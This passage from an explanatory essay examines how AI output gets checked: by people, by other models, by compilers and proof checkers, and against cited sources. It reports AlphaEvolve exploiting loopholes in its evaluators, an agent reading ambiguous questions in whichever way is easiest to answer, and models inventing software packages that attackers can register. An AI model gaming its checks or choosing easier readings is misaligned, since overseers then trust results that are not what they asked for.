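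In both cases 0.85% of the finished work is still wrong. A better model saves the worker time, but the finished work doesn't become more accurate until the model is so good that the worker stops checking. Making drafts easier to check, for instance by attaching sources, reduces the errors that get through. Whether the final error rate stays exactly constant depends on the assumed shape of the search curve, and Lijo finds that the rate drifts somewhat under other assumptions.

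Workers who trust the model too much appear more productive than they are. In Lijo's example, workers who believe the error rate is a tenth of its true value save about 12 minutes per draft but cause enough extra errors to lose 33.5 minutes overall. Lijo also tested this with an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When the prompt understated the drafting model's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. People may behave differently, but the experiment suggests that a misleading accuracy figure can do harm even if the model hasn't changed.

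A worker also has to check many drafts before it is safe to stop. By the same reasoning as for the clinic's sample of 100 notes, showing that the error rate is below 0.85% would take 352 error-free drafts in a row, all on the same kind of task.

Cheaper checks are worth running more often. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers and found that leading general models cost about four cents per error caught, while Refine.ink, a specialised paid service, cost $8.77. Neither price includes the time an author needs to sort real errors from false alarms.

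### Who pays for the check and who bears the loss

The condition above assumes that whoever pays for the check also bears the loss, which is often untrue. Suppose a check costs $30 and would prevent $90 of expected losses. If the company deciding whether to check would bear only a tenth of any loss, the check is worth $9 to it, so it skips the check to save $30 and leaves others with $81 of expected losses. A clinician who checks an AI scribe's note also spends their own time, while much of the harm from a mistake falls on the patient.

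Skipping a check can be reasonable when a model is accurate enough that checking costs more than it saves. But people who bear little of the loss from errors will stop checking well before that point. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the pressure to skip checks will grow because the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it, which gives firms a reason to deploy unverified output. This prediction comes from an economic model and would be weaker wherever verification also becomes cheap.

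Penalties can correct the mismatch. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI-written briefs because sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to their reputation make skipping the check worse for them than doing it. Some legal theorists would go further and place liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply.

It also matters how many people have to repeat the same check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures a scientific argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If 300 students each spent ten minutes checking the same AI-written handout, they would spend a total of 50 hours. A tutor could check it carefully in five hours and would probably catch more errors. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study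 of AI-written materials in a university course, recommends that a named tutor check them before release, particularly in large introductory courses, where this costs least per student. It also says universities should count this work in tutors' paid hours. Otherwise, the saving comes partly from unpaid work by graduate teachers.

### A second model as the checker

Asking another language model to check an answer costs very little, so even a weak check can pay for itself. But a second check is worth less than the first because fewer errors remain to catch. In the $1,000 example with p = 0.9, a first checker that catches 90% of errors is worth $90 per output, and a second, independent one of the same quality is worth $9.

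A second check removes fewer errors if it tends to miss the same ones as the first. If two checkers each accept 30% of wrong outputs and their mistakes are independent, 9% of wrong outputs get past both. If the second instead accepts 70% of the wrong outputs that the first accepted, 21% get past both.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A model that acts as a judge will often accept a wrong answer that it would also have given.

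The problem is worst when a model checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of wrong answers. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, since the model made the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time.

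Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found across 37 models that checkers from a different model family improved results more than self-checking did. Checking also helped less with factual questions than with mathematics and logic puzzles, because checking a recalled fact takes roughly the same knowledge as recalling it, while a completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve.

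Adding more judges and taking a vote doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But Iyengar found a similar pattern in mathematics, where the answers are not a matter of opinion: at least six of eight model judges accepted a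 third of the wrong answers. Repeated votes did help on a set of difficult science questions, so a deployer has to test whether they help on its own task.

Second models seem more useful when they list specific errors instead of voting on the whole output. In the peer-review test, the best single model found 71 of the 100 planted errors, while the leading general models together found 91. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of them, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. Some of that gain may have come from the second reviewer being more capable, because two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well. Pooling lists works better than voting because only one reviewer has to find each error, though someone then has to check more false alarms.

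Jin and colleagues reduced false accepts by having the checking model identify a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, look for that detail in the image without seeing either answer, and only then decide whether to accept the proposed answer. The false-accept rate was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that judged without relying on the proposed answer, even though the same model did all the checking.

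## Checks by compilers, tests and proof checkers

A compiler or proof checker applies fixed rules and gives the same result whoever wrote the text, so it doesn't share a language model's blind spots. Its false-accept rate can be close to zero for the property it tests, but that property is usually narrower than what the user wants.

The table lists the main automatic checkers, roughly from weakest to strongest.

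| Checker | What goes in | What it tests | What a pass guarantees | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser and compiler | Program text | Whether the text follows the language's grammar and can be translated | The program can start | What it computes |
| Type checker | Program text with declared types | Whether each operation gets the kind of data it expects | No mix-ups between, say, text and numbers in the checked code | Wrong values of the right kind |
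| Test suite | A program, chosen inputs and expected results | Whether the results match | Correct results on those inputs, if the expected results are right | All other inputs |
| Numerical scorer | A program or a mathematical object | How well it does on a formula | This candidate reaches this score | Whether the score measures what the user wants |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a proof | Whether every step follows from the rules | The statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what its author meant |

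### A function that passes

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that recognises leap years and gets this:

```python
def is_leap(year: int) -> bool:
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function returns "true" when the year is divisible by 4. But years that end in 00 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 2100 won't be.

The parser accepts the function because its syntax is valid. The type checker confirms that it takes a whole number and returns a true-or-false value. The programmer then tests it on 2023, 2024 and 2000, and it gets all three right. The wrong rule and the right one give the same answer for 2000, so that test doesn't check the exception, although it appears to. A scorer that counted correct answers for every year from 1901 to 2099 would give the function full marks.

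With a proof assistant, the programmer would write down the full calendar rule and try to prove that the function agrees with it for every year. The proof would fail because the function is wrong about 2100, and the attempt would expose the error. But a programmer who believed that every fourth year is a leap year might write that down as the rule, and the proof would then succeed even though the function is wrong.

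These checks all compare the function with something else somebody wrote, such as the expected results or the formal rule. If the same model writes the function and its tests, one misunderstanding can end up in both.

### Packages that do not exist

A program that uses a nonexistent package normally fails at once, unless an attacker has registered the name. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) made the first large measurement of how often models invent such names, using 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, packages that did not exist made up 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models. The models invented 205,474 different names. There was already some evidence that people would install such packages. Bar Lanyado had registered a harmless package under a name that models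 kept inventing, and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months, though automated systems probably account for some of those (Willison, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*).

Churilov gave Spracklen and colleagues' prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The best of them invented 3.63% of its package references, about the same as the best model of 2024 (3.59%). The gap between commercial and open models had closed for DeepSeek V3.2, the one leading open model in the comparison. Small open models still do far worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight of them, and the worst result was 63.1%, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model recommending Rust packages.

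All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registers one could reach users of several companies' products. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed.

Users can also introduce the false name themselves. In *Refusing the Impossible (2026)*, 16 of 17 models treated a nonexistent package as real when asked for help with it. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip. The model with the lowest hallucination rate in the study described another nonexistent package as Microsoft's, which gives the reader a reason not to look it up.

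Software can compare each name with a list of real packages. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes doing this while the code is being generated, so that the model never writes an invented name. But the check depends on the list. Churilov's first results were about a quarter too high, partly because the list was out of date and partly because some packages go by a different name inside a program than in the registry. A product with the same faults would reject correct code. The check would also accept a malicious package, because its name is on the list as soon as an attacker registers it.

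### Code that passes its tests and is still not good enough

Developers often measure coding ability with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the project's code), and an automated grader tests it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked how many of the passing patches would satisfy the projects' maintainers (METR, 2026).

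Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They also approved only 68% of 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had previously accepted. METR therefore divided the AI models' approval rates by 68%, so that a model whose patches were approved as often as the human ones would score 100%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader.

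Maintainers rejected some of these patches because they did not fix the problem or broke other parts of the program, and others because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Poor style matters far more in a program that others will maintain for years than in a script that someone runs once. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and later models may do better.

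OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so tests may also reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems for which maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests.

### Generate-and-test systems

With a reliable checker, people can use an unreliable model for difficult work by having the model propose solutions until one passes. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general design for this. The paper deals mainly with planning problems, where the task is to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

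The model receives the problem and proposes a plan. Programs called critics then examine the plan. "Hard" critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible at its point in the plan and whether the plan stays within budget. "Soft" critics assess matters such as style, and can be language models. Another component collects the criticisms and sends them back to the model, which proposes another plan. The system returns a plan only when it passes every hard critic.

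In Blocks World, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, GPT-4 on its own solved about a third of the problems. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a program that checks plans, it solved 82%. When the objects and actions had disguised names, the success rate with feedback was only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a workable plan. The checker had still approved every plan the system returned, so whether users can trust a returned plan depends on the checker, not on how often the model finds one.

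Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that language models cannot plan or check their own reasoning. That claim has held up poorly, given the mathematics that models have since produced. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, already found that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, proposed better plans and seemed to gain more from the checker's feedback. The case for an external checker doesn't depend on the claim, because better models also make mistakes that their users can't see.

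A plan that passes is correct only relative to the critics' description of the world. If the critic for a travel plan uses last year's timetable, the plan can pass and the traveller can still miss the train. The design therefore needs experts in the field to approve the description once, and end users to make clear what they want for each problem. It keeps people out of the loop itself because reading every failed plan would take too much of their time.

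AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, scores programs instead of accepting or rejecting them. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns a number. Language models repeatedly write variants of the better programs found so far, and the evaluator scores each variant. For many mathematical problems, each program searches for the best mathematical object it can find in a fixed time, such as 100 seconds.

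Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a scheduling rule found this way recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. The system also found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on a method from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it 20% of the time. A high score shows that a solution is good but doesn't rule out a better one.

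Flaws in the evaluator can let wrong answers through. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and saw it exploit loopholes in their evaluators. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can only test a finite number of points, so the search can find a function that is positive at those points and negative between them. This is the same kind of failure as the leap-year error, but a search for high scores is more likely to find such gaps than a programmer who makes an honest mistake.

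Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours to set up a typical problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering constraints that they had not thought to write down and that AlphaEvolve's solutions had to meet to be valid. Google added a stricter check in chip design. When AlphaEvolve proposed a simpler arithmetic circuit, the circuit had to pass verification that it still did the same job as the original.

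For one of the mathematical problems, Georgiev and colleagues obtained a proof as well as a score. AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked for many prime numbers, and another AI system derived a formula for its size and a proof of the formula. The mathematicians compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, which gave them some confidence in it. A third system then translated the proof into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and this confirmed the formula for every prime it covered. In four and five dimensions, the proofs were too hard for the translation system, so the mathematicians had to check them by hand.

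### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and leave out steps that a specialist can fill in. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to cover such gaps with plausible filler because, unlike a human colleague, they have no reputation to lose by being wrong. A proof assistant such as Lean requires every step.

Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, works like a type checker with much more precise types. An ordinary type might be "whole number", but a type in Lean can be an entire mathematical statement, and a proof of that statement is an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns a proof of A into a proof of B, and it accepts only a proof of exactly A, not of a similar statement. The kernel checks every step this way, then confirms that the result has the type of the stated theorem. It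 applies the same checks whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

Lean can accept a file that proves less than it appears to. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, which Lean allows with a warning, or declare an extra axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* therefore specifies that its proof has no such placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A proof had been known since the 1990s, and people expected translating it into Lean to take years, but Claude completed the translation in 11 days in August 2026.

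Anthropic reports that the result is 13 million lines long, which would take five months to read at one line per second without a break. But a reader who trusts the kernel only has to check the final statement and the definitions it uses, and for Fermat's theorem these involve only basic arithmetic. The kernel is software and could contain a bug, but checking a result in a second, independent system reduces that risk.

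### Two results from 2026

Some results are easy to check even without a proof assistant. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take several complex numbers and return equally many, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant, computed from the map's derivatives, shows whether nearby inputs always give different outputs. If it is a constant other than zero, they do. The conjecture held that in this case no two inputs at all can give the same output. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable:

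$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone comfortable with fractions can confirm these outputs. At the second point, for example, 1 + xy is −1/2, so the first entry is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Checking the determinant takes more algebra, but it is routine.

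Finding the map was much harder. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, writes that the determinant of such a map could have more than a thousand non-constant terms, all of which must cancel. A general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. On the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026) verified the map in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and versions in Lean appeared too. Their Isabelle verification also proves that the entries of the formal Jacobian are the map's partial derivatives.

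Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude at about the same time whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample, presumably because its training text was older than the discovery. Anyone could check the map by doing the calculation, without trusting Claude, but someone who relied on the chat answer would have been misinformed.

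The number theory that Google DeepMind posted on 2 December 2026 is much harder for a person to check. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems, and the class group measures how badly. In the 1980s, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted statistical patterns in class groups. Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, proved one of these predictions, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The prediction is that for one family of number systems, a certain part of the class group has an average size of exactly 2. A second paper proved a related result.

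DeepMind checked the main theorems of both papers in Lean, with no additional axioms. Human readers still have to compare the formal statements with the theorems in the papers, and the definitions involved go far beyond basic arithmetic. As Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) points out, this comparison requires the Lean files, which DeepMind said it would add soon.

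Comparing the formal statement with the intended theorem matters because a system can correctly prove the wrong statement. DeepMind's team found that an earlier mathematical agent, Aletheia, tended to read ambiguous questions in whichever way made them easiest to answer, according to InfoQ (2026). If such an agent also wrote the formal statement, it might choose an easier theorem than the mathematician intended, and the proof checker would accept a correct proof of it.

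### Who answers for what the checker does not test

Responsibility falls most naturally on whoever decides that a passed check is good enough to act on. For the leap-year function, that is the programmer or company that puts it into use. They know whether the software will need to handle dates in 2100, while the developers of the model and the compiler do not. Someone who writes an evaluator for AlphaEvolve is in the same position, and so is a company that lets an AI agent release any code that passes its tests. If the agent also wrote the tests, the company still has to find out what they cover.

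In mathematics, the person who announces a theorem should confirm that the formal statement matches the announcement. Mathematicians have begun to write down wider duties, and a proof checker's kernel can't test whether researchers have met them. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, asks researchers to disclose their use of AI and credit earlier work, and warns them against announcing results before other mathematicians can evaluate them.

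Invented packages are a harder case. In Conffab's excerpt from *LLMs can’t stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything*, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation says users should check a model's output against reality before putting it into operation. This is sound advice for a professional, but a beginner may not know that a package can be fake. Churilov notes that neither of the main registries for Python and JavaScript reviews first-time uploads. The deployer of a coding assistant that installs packages is better placed to check them, because it can build a single check for all its users that looks up each package's age and publisher before installation.

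There is no checker of this kind for most of what people ask language models. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) observes that clinical medicine, complex biology and the social sciences often lack cheap, clear and reliable evaluators.

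## Checks against cited sources

For most factual questions, a source is the closest thing to a test suite. The usefulness of the links in a chatbot's or search engine's answer depends on how the software chose them and whether anyone opens them.

### How an answer gets its links

The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation, which *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares to an open-book setting. The software first turns the user's question into a search. It may match keywords, or convert the question and the documents into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It then adds passages from the best matches to the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer. The model may add the links as it writes, or a later step may match finished sentences to pages.

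The search can find the wrong page. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research product, about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool returned a real case decided by a different judge, probably because the text often used the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name was William Luther.

The model can also find the right page but give an answer that contradicts it. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Google's software found a tourism website that identified the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, as the Little River, but its answer named the Neuse River.

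A research tool can omit the citations that readers most need. Magesh and colleagues observed Westlaw's research product making claims based on overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspected that the product added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw's database marked as overruled.

Finally, the cited page can be wrong. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, wrote a blog post ranking himself first among technology journalists in a hot-dog-eating championship he had invented. A day later, Google's answer listed him first and mentioned his victory.

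The museum in Bob Marley's former home opened in 1986. The table shows four ways an answer about the year could turn out.

| Outcome | Answer | Linked page | What a reader finds on opening the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and grounded | 1986 | A newspaper report from the day after the opening | Confirmation of a right answer |
| True but ungrounded | 1986 | Photographs of the museum with no date | No support for a right answer |
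| False though the source is right | 1987 | The same newspaper report | The mistake |
| False because the source is | 1987 | A page that gives 1987 | Confirmation of a wrong answer |

Opening a cited link exposes a false answer if the source is right, but makes the answer more convincing if the source is also wrong. Cited sources can also fail to settle the question. For example, Google's AI Overview gave 1987 as an opening year and linked to a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1987 and another year.

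### The Oumi audit of Google's AI Overviews

The Marley answer comes from an audit that Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, carried out for the New York Times. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved AI Overviews from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

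The questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of factual questions that each have a single undisputed answer. For each question, Oumi's software saved the overview and the passages it linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview with the answer in SimpleQA. HallOumi++, Oumi's model for detecting unsupported statements, then judged whether the linked passages supported each claim in the overview. An overview counted as fully supported only if every claim passed.

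The accuracy measure therefore covers only the answer to the question, while the support measure covers everything in the overview. An overview that gave the right year with a link confirming it, but added an unsourced remark about the building, would count as correct and ungrounded. The share of correct answers whose main point a reader could not confirm is probably well below 56%. HallOumi++ also judged only the linked passages, so it could have missed support elsewhere on the same page.

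The sources supported 67% of the claims in the overviews. Only 39% of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported. Oumi used the same method in both rounds, so the method's limits don't readily explain why support got worse. Longer overviews could explain part of the decline.

*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) reports Google's objections that SimpleQA is full of errors, that Oumi used one AI to grade another, and that the questions do not reflect what people search for. On the errors, Oumi answered that Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA result on a smaller version that Google has corrected. But a gap of three percentage points would be a third of a 9% error rate. On the grading, Oumi checked HallOumi's judgements by hand on a small sample of 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives.

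The objection about the choice of questions seems the strongest. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one older OpenAI model had answered incorrectly, so ordinary searches probably produce fewer errors. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this objection was "somewhat valid", though he considered outside testing crucial. The choice of questions cannot explain the change between October and February, since both rounds used the same set.

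The most widely repeated figure, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, is based on the assumption that every search produces an AI overview. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would mean 51 million wrong answers. But in a study of American users in March 2025, 18% of searches produced an overview. At that rate, the figure would be about 9 million, and lower still if ordinary questions are easier than the ones tested.

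### Legal research products

Legal publishers promised early on that retrieval would prevent hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put about 200 questions to three products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

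Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on one in three. All three did better than GPT-4 working without a database. Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's product cited a Supreme Court judgment for the opposite of what the court decided, and Lexis+ AI presented a rule as current law while citing the case that overturned it.

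The products have changed since then. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three other legal products and ChatGPT, which could search the web, on 200 research questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, and all four scored higher than lawyers working without generative AI. The legal products averaged six points more than ChatGPT for citing valid and relevant sources. The Westlaw and Lexis products were not in the test, and vendors could withdraw before publication, so the results may overstate how well legal products perform in general.

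Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested Westlaw and Lexis on a harder task, using the tools both companies sell for comparing the laws of all fifty states. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%, while answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool often treated a law on a related subject as the answer. When asked which states can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, it cited laws about deducting child support. Lexis's tool missed 71% of the provisions it should have found. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per question, so Afane and colleagues had to cut the background information they gave it, which may have lowered its score.

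The answer key, which lawyers at the US Department of Labor had compiled over six months, had large gaps. Afane and colleagues also tested STARA, a slower research tool that some of them had helped develop, and it appeared to have listed 181 provisions that did not exist. They read the statutes and found that 135 of these were real provisions the department had missed. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. They did not correct the commercial tools' scores this way, but in a sample of three questions, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives were right, so a correction would probably have helped it much less.

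These tests don't show how often the current Westlaw and Lexis products make errors on ordinary research questions, but errors still occur. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* notes that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

### How often readers open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 68,879 different searches made by 900 American adults in March 2025. On pages with an AI Overview, users clicked on one of its cited sources in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% on pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% for pages without one.

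These differences remained when *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) accounted for the length and form of the question and for each person's habits. But the data are observational, so they cannot show that the overviews caused the differences. Pew reran the searches in April to see which ones produced an overview, so some users may have seen a different page in March.

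The 1% figure probably understates checking. It counts only the first three sources in each overview, and some people may have checked the answer through an ordinary result or another search. Many searches are also too trivial to be worth checking. Participants in a user study of chatbots opened links more often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports the highest rates for ChatGPT, where participants hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems whose references were less accurate.

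Surveys give higher numbers. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey for a publishers' association in which 34% of respondents said they would click at least one media link in a Google search with an AI Overview. The survey and the Pew study differ in country and date, but people probably also overestimate how often they check.

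Links can make people trust an answer more even if the linked pages have nothing to do with it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants saw a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, included broken and irrelevant links and found no evidence that participants noticed them, even when they spent more time and effort on the task. These findings are a practical reason to agree with a Munich court that a reader's ability to check an answer is no defence for the company that provides it.

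### Automatic comparison with the source

Software can also make the comparison, using a language model to check whether the cited text supports each claim. HallOumi++ and the judge in the HalluHard benchmark both work this way. On HalluHard, search removed most invented references but left many unsupported claims.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how well such checkers work on legal documents. They took excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them, such as nonexistent cases, altered quotations and misstated rulings. They also added 300 model-written descriptions of rulings, most of them wrong. AI agents then looked for the errors using web search and CourtListener, a free database of American judgments.

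An agent running on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right. For every 100 errors, the GPT-5 agent would miss about 16 and raise about 120 false alarms, while Claude Code would miss about 37 and raise about 20. A law firm that reviews every flag by hand might prefer the GPT-5 agent, since dismissing a false alarm takes a few minutes and a missed error could do far more harm. A larger share of the flags would be false in a carefully written brief with few errors.

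The GPT-5 agent found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated rulings, but only 53% of wrong page references. Page numbers for many judgments are available only in Westlaw and Lexis, which the agents could not use. Gaps in CourtListener, a free database, also caused false alarms. Of 132 genuine citations that a lookup there did not find, GPT-5 flagged 25% as false and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 66%. The agents also found more than ten citation mistakes that people had made in the original briefs.

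Even a perfect comparison would test only whether the source supports the claim. Google's answer about Germain's hot-dog title would pass, because his blog post supports it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that in law the source must also have authority over the question, which depends on factors such as the jurisdiction, the date and the court. A checker could find the exact sentence in a judgment but miss that a higher court later overturned that judgment.

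### When a citation makes an answer checkable

A citation makes an answer checkable when it leads to a passage that settles the question and that the reader has reason to trust. One error found in the Oumi audit was a Google overview's claim that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him, so anyone who opened the link and looked for his name could have corrected the mistake. With the Marley answer, a reader who opened all three links would still not have known which year was right.

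Whether a reader can check a citation also depends on their access to legal databases. Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian ruling that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", the country's free database of judgments. The United States has no complete free equivalent. The federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial databases charge up to $100 per query, so a law firm with a subscription can check citations that someone representing themselves cannot.

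If nobody compares an answer with the pages it cites, the citations only make the answer look checked. The deployer could make this comparison before showing the answer, and is better placed to do so than an outsider. Google, for example, can look up which passages its model received, whereas Oumi had to guess. The deployer could then remove or mark unsupported claims, though it would still have to judge whether a page such as Germain's should be used as a source.

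## Checks by people

When no compiler, test or source can settle whether an output is right, only a person can check it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. How much this protects against errors depends on how often reviewers accept wrong outputs, which was about 60% of the time in one recent experiment with planted errors and 80% in another.

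Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces an older, related worry about industrial process control to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation". Bainbridge observed that automating routine work turns operators into supervisors, who then lack the practice they would need to take over when the automation fails. Someone who follows an accurate machine will usually be right, but it is hard to notice the cases where the machine is wrong.

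### Experiments with planted errors

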